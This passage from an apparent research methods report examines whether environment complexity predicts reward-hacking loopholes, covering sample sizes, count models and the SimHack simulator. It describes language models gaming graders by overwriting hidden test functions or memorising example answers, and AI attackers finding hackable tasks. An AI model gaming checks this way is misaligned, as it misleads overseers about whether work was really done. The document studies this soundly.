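If the number of states drove loopholes, the clock would be the riskiest change by far, because it multiplies the states by 100 while the camera cover only doubles them. The action count predicts equal risk for the useless button and the camera cover. The number of unconstrained variables rises only for the clock. Coupled variables, causal depth and the grader's coverage predict no difference between the four rooms.

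The count of effects and the count of actions that reach the grader's inputs both match the last row. Adding a second door would make the two counts differ, since it gives the robot a new effect but no way to fake a clean room. Another variant would let the robot switch the camera to black and white. This changes the grader's input without hiding any dirt, so the count of actions that reach the grader's inputs would rise even though there is no new loophole.

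We chose these variants knowing where the loophole was, so we can use them only to rule out measures. To show that a measure predicts loopholes, the main experiment needs environments whose loopholes are unknown at the start.

### Planted loopholes, uneven searches and linked measures

Planting more loopholes in larger environments, as Singha did with traps in larger grids, creates the correlation between size and loopholes that the test is meant to look for. Planted loopholes are safe to use in this test only if every environment gets the same number and the experimenter leaves them out of the final count.

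Planted loopholes are still useful for checking whether auditors find a smaller share of loopholes as environments grow. Suppose small environments have 10 accidental loopholes each and large ones have 18. If auditors find 90 percent of them in the small environments and 50 percent in the large ones, they report 9 in each, which hides the real difference. If they also find 9 of 10 planted loopholes in the small environments and 5 of 10 in the large ones, the experimenter can detect the drop and correct the counts, as long as the planted loopholes are about as hard to find as the accidental ones.

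A loophole count can depend more on the searcher than on the environment. When Rajan replaced the original attacker, Claude Sonnet 4, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and kept the same prompt, the hackable share of the same 49 tasks rose from 22.4 percent to an average of 57.8 percent over three runs. Those runs found 28, 29 and 28 hackable tasks. Together they found 35, so each run missed at least six, even though the counts were similar.

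The simplest rule is to give every environment the same number of attempts. The experimenter should also plot the cumulative number of loopholes found against the number of attempts. If the count has levelled off in the small environments but is still climbing in the large ones, the totals aren't comparable.

Another difficulty is that measures of complexity tend to rise together. In the software study by El Emam and colleagues, one complexity measure had a correlation of 0.88 with the size of the code. Separating the effects of two measures that closely related takes about

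1 / (1 − 0.88²) = 4.4

times as many environments as it would if they were unrelated. It is cheaper to break the link by design. For example, an experimenter can build all four combinations of few or many states with few or many actions.

### Why thousands of tasks may be ten observations

Tasks that share a grader also share its flaws, so the 8,614 tasks in the ten benchmarks that Wang and colleagues audited are not 8,614 independent observations. A standard formula gives the number of independent observations that such data are worth:

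effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Here N is the number of tasks, m is the number per grader, and ρ measures how alike tasks with the same grader are, from 0 (no more than any two tasks) to 1 (identical). With 861 tasks per benchmark, which is the average here, the result is:

| Similarity within a benchmark (ρ) | Effective number of observations |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 8,614 |
| 0.1 | 99 |
| 0.5 | 20 |
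| 1 | 10 |

This penalty applies to a measure whose value varies mainly between graders. If a family of environments shares one grader and the measure varies within the family, comparing those environments largely cancels out the grader's flaws. Twenty families of five variants are therefore far more informative than 100 tasks from one benchmark.

Repeating runs doesn't add environments either. Shihab and colleagues varied three properties of the reward at two levels each, in five environments with 15 random seeds, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 5 × 15 = 600 runs. Those runs provide a lot of evidence about the five environments, but a comparison across environments still has a sample size of five.

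Rajan found a 14-point gap in pass rates between hackable tasks and others. The gap appeared in 123 of the 134 submissions, but this consistency can mislead because the submissions share the same 49 tasks. To test the gap, Rajan drew 2,000 random sets of tasks, matched for difficulty, and treated each set as if its tasks were the hackable ones. Eight percent of the random sets produced a gap at least as large, so the original gap could easily be due to chance.

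The tasks that Claude Sonnet 5.5 hacked had a larger gap of 28.6 points, which random sets almost never matched. But most of this gap arose because some tasks are easier to pass, honestly or otherwise. When Rajan compared the hackable tasks only with random sets of equally passable ones, the gap was no longer statistically significant for a single run of the attacker, but it was significant for the three runs combined.

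The same kind of test works for a complexity measure. The experimenter shuffles the measure's values among the variants within each family and recalculates the result, repeats this thousands of times, and checks how often the shuffled values do as well as the real ones.

### Analysing the counts

**Count models** suit data that can't fall below zero and are often exactly zero. The simplest is Poisson regression, which assumes

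log(expected number of loopholes) = a + b × measure.

If the measure is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states and b is 0.05, each doubling of the number of states multiplies the expected number of loopholes by e^0.05, or about 1.05. Multiplying the expected number by the share of planted loopholes the auditors found adjusts for an incomplete search.

Poisson regression also assumes that, among environments with the same expected count, the variance of the counts equals their mean. Real loopholes probably cluster, which would make the variance larger. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* reports 323 hackable tasks out of 1,968. If loopholes were scattered at random at a single rate, only about 9 percent of those 323 tasks would have more than one, but the paper reports that many do. A negative binomial model is safer because it has an extra parameter for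 this additional variance. With the ordinary Poisson model, a weak relationship could look more certain than it is.

**Rank correlation** needs fewer assumptions. The experimenter ranks the environments by the measure and again by the number of loopholes, then calculates the correlation between the two rankings. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no tendency either way, and −1 means the reverse order. Only the order matters, so using the number of states or its logarithm gives the same result. Environments with no loopholes tie with one another, and many such ties make the result less informative.

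**Prediction on unseen environments** is the most demanding test. The experimenter fits the model on some families of environments and predicts the loophole counts in others. Each family stays entirely on one side of the split, so that a shared grader can't make the predictions look better than they are. The predictions have to beat a simple baseline, such as always guessing the average count from the families used for fitting. A tougher baseline uses only the number of lines in the grader.

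### How many environments are needed

The sample size depends on two conventions. The test should have a 5 percent chance of finding a relationship when there is none (the significance level) and an 80 percent chance of detecting a relationship of the stated size if it exists (the power).

For a correlation r, the calculation uses the transformed value z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) with n environments. The significance level requires a result 1.96 standard errors from zero, and the power adds another 0.84, so

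n = 3 + (2.80 / z)².

For r = 0.3, z is 0.31 and n is about 85. The table gives the results for other correlations. The last column shows how often the higher-scoring of two random environments would also have more loopholes, if scores and loophole counts both follow a bell curve. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

| Correlation | Environments needed | Variation explained | Correct choice between two |
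| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.06 | about 2,200 | 0.4% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 783 | 1% | 53% |
| 0.3 | 85 | 9% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 29 | 25% | 67% |
| 0.7 | 14 | 49% | 75% |

Rank correlations need slightly larger samples. The sample sizes above also apply only if the environments are independent. If the measure varies only between graders, each grader serves five environments, and ρ is 0.5, then detecting a correlation of 0.3 takes three times as many environments, or 255 environments with 51 graders.

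Karwowski and colleagues found a correlation of −0.06 between the number of actions and lost reward in random environments. With 2,200 environments, a correlation of that size would probably be statistically significant, but it would be useless for prediction. It would explain about 0.4 percent of the variation (0.06² = 0.0036), and using it would shrink the typical prediction error by only 0.2 percent.

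With fewer than about 1 / 0.06² = 280 environments to fit on, using the measure would make predictions worse on average, because the error in estimating the strength of the relationship outweighs the gain. The experimenter would do better to guess the average loophole count for every environment.

### Predicting from the agent's behaviour instead

Someone who mainly wants to know whether an agent will hack could study the agent's behaviour instead of measuring the environment's complexity. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) predicts the onset of reward hacking before a training run begins. Onset is the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts are hacks.

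They trained language models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems, using two kinds of loophole:

- **Overwrite.** The prompt mentions a function that will test the program but doesn't show it. The model can write its own version of the function, and a program that passes this version earns full reward.
- **Lazy.** The prompt includes a few worked examples, and passing those is enough for full reward. The model can store the example answers and solve nothing else.

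The data come from 325 training runs, 305 of them with the overwrite loophole. The runs use 33 training recipes, which differ in features such as the starting model, problem order, learning rate and number of attempts per problem.

For each problem, the simulator stores the probabilities that the model solves it correctly, hacks it, or does something else. It doesn't model the network itself. At each simulated step, it samples attempts from these probabilities, then adjusts the probabilities according to which attempts earned reward. A successful hack on one problem can also make hacking more likely on others. The simulator estimates the strength of these effects from a few completed runs.

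In the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model under one recipe. They then used it to predict the onset for the larger model under eight recipes, with only samples of the larger model's behaviour before training. The table compares this method with using five real runs of each recipe to predict five others.

| Method | Average error in the median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
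| --- | --- | --- |
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the same recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |

Both methods had zero error on one recipe, presumably because its runs never reached the threshold. For such runs, the researchers recorded the last training step as the onset. Without that recipe, the errors are 12.9 and 26.9 percent. With only eight recipes, the rank correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.35 to 0.97.

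Some models that hacked more before training took longer to reach the threshold, so the initial hacking rate did not determine the onset. Four problem orders that the researchers chose with the simulator's help delayed the onset by 96.6 percent on average compared with four simpler orders. The problems and the loophole were the same throughout, so an experiment that compares environments by how soon agents hack also has to keep the training recipe fixed.

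A model's current hacking rate can also be a misleading predictor later in training. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) scores a partly trained model by probing it with answers that pass a flawed reward but fail the true one. Models that hacked less than 5 percent of the time but had high scores were hacking 37 percent of the time 20 steps later. Those that already hacked 15 to 30 percent of the time but had low scores reached only 25 percent.

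SimHack hasn't yet been shown to predict accurately in new environments. The runs it learned from and the runs it predicted used the same pool of problems and the same loophole, so the results show only that it can predict across training recipes. It also needs completed runs in the environment, although these can need little compute. The ten small runs took about 133 hours of processor time, less than three runs of the larger model took. A complexity measure could be computed before any training, and it could in principle predict loopholes that no agent has used yet. To justify using one to predict exploit rates, an experimenter should show that adding it to the results of a short pilot run improves the forecast.
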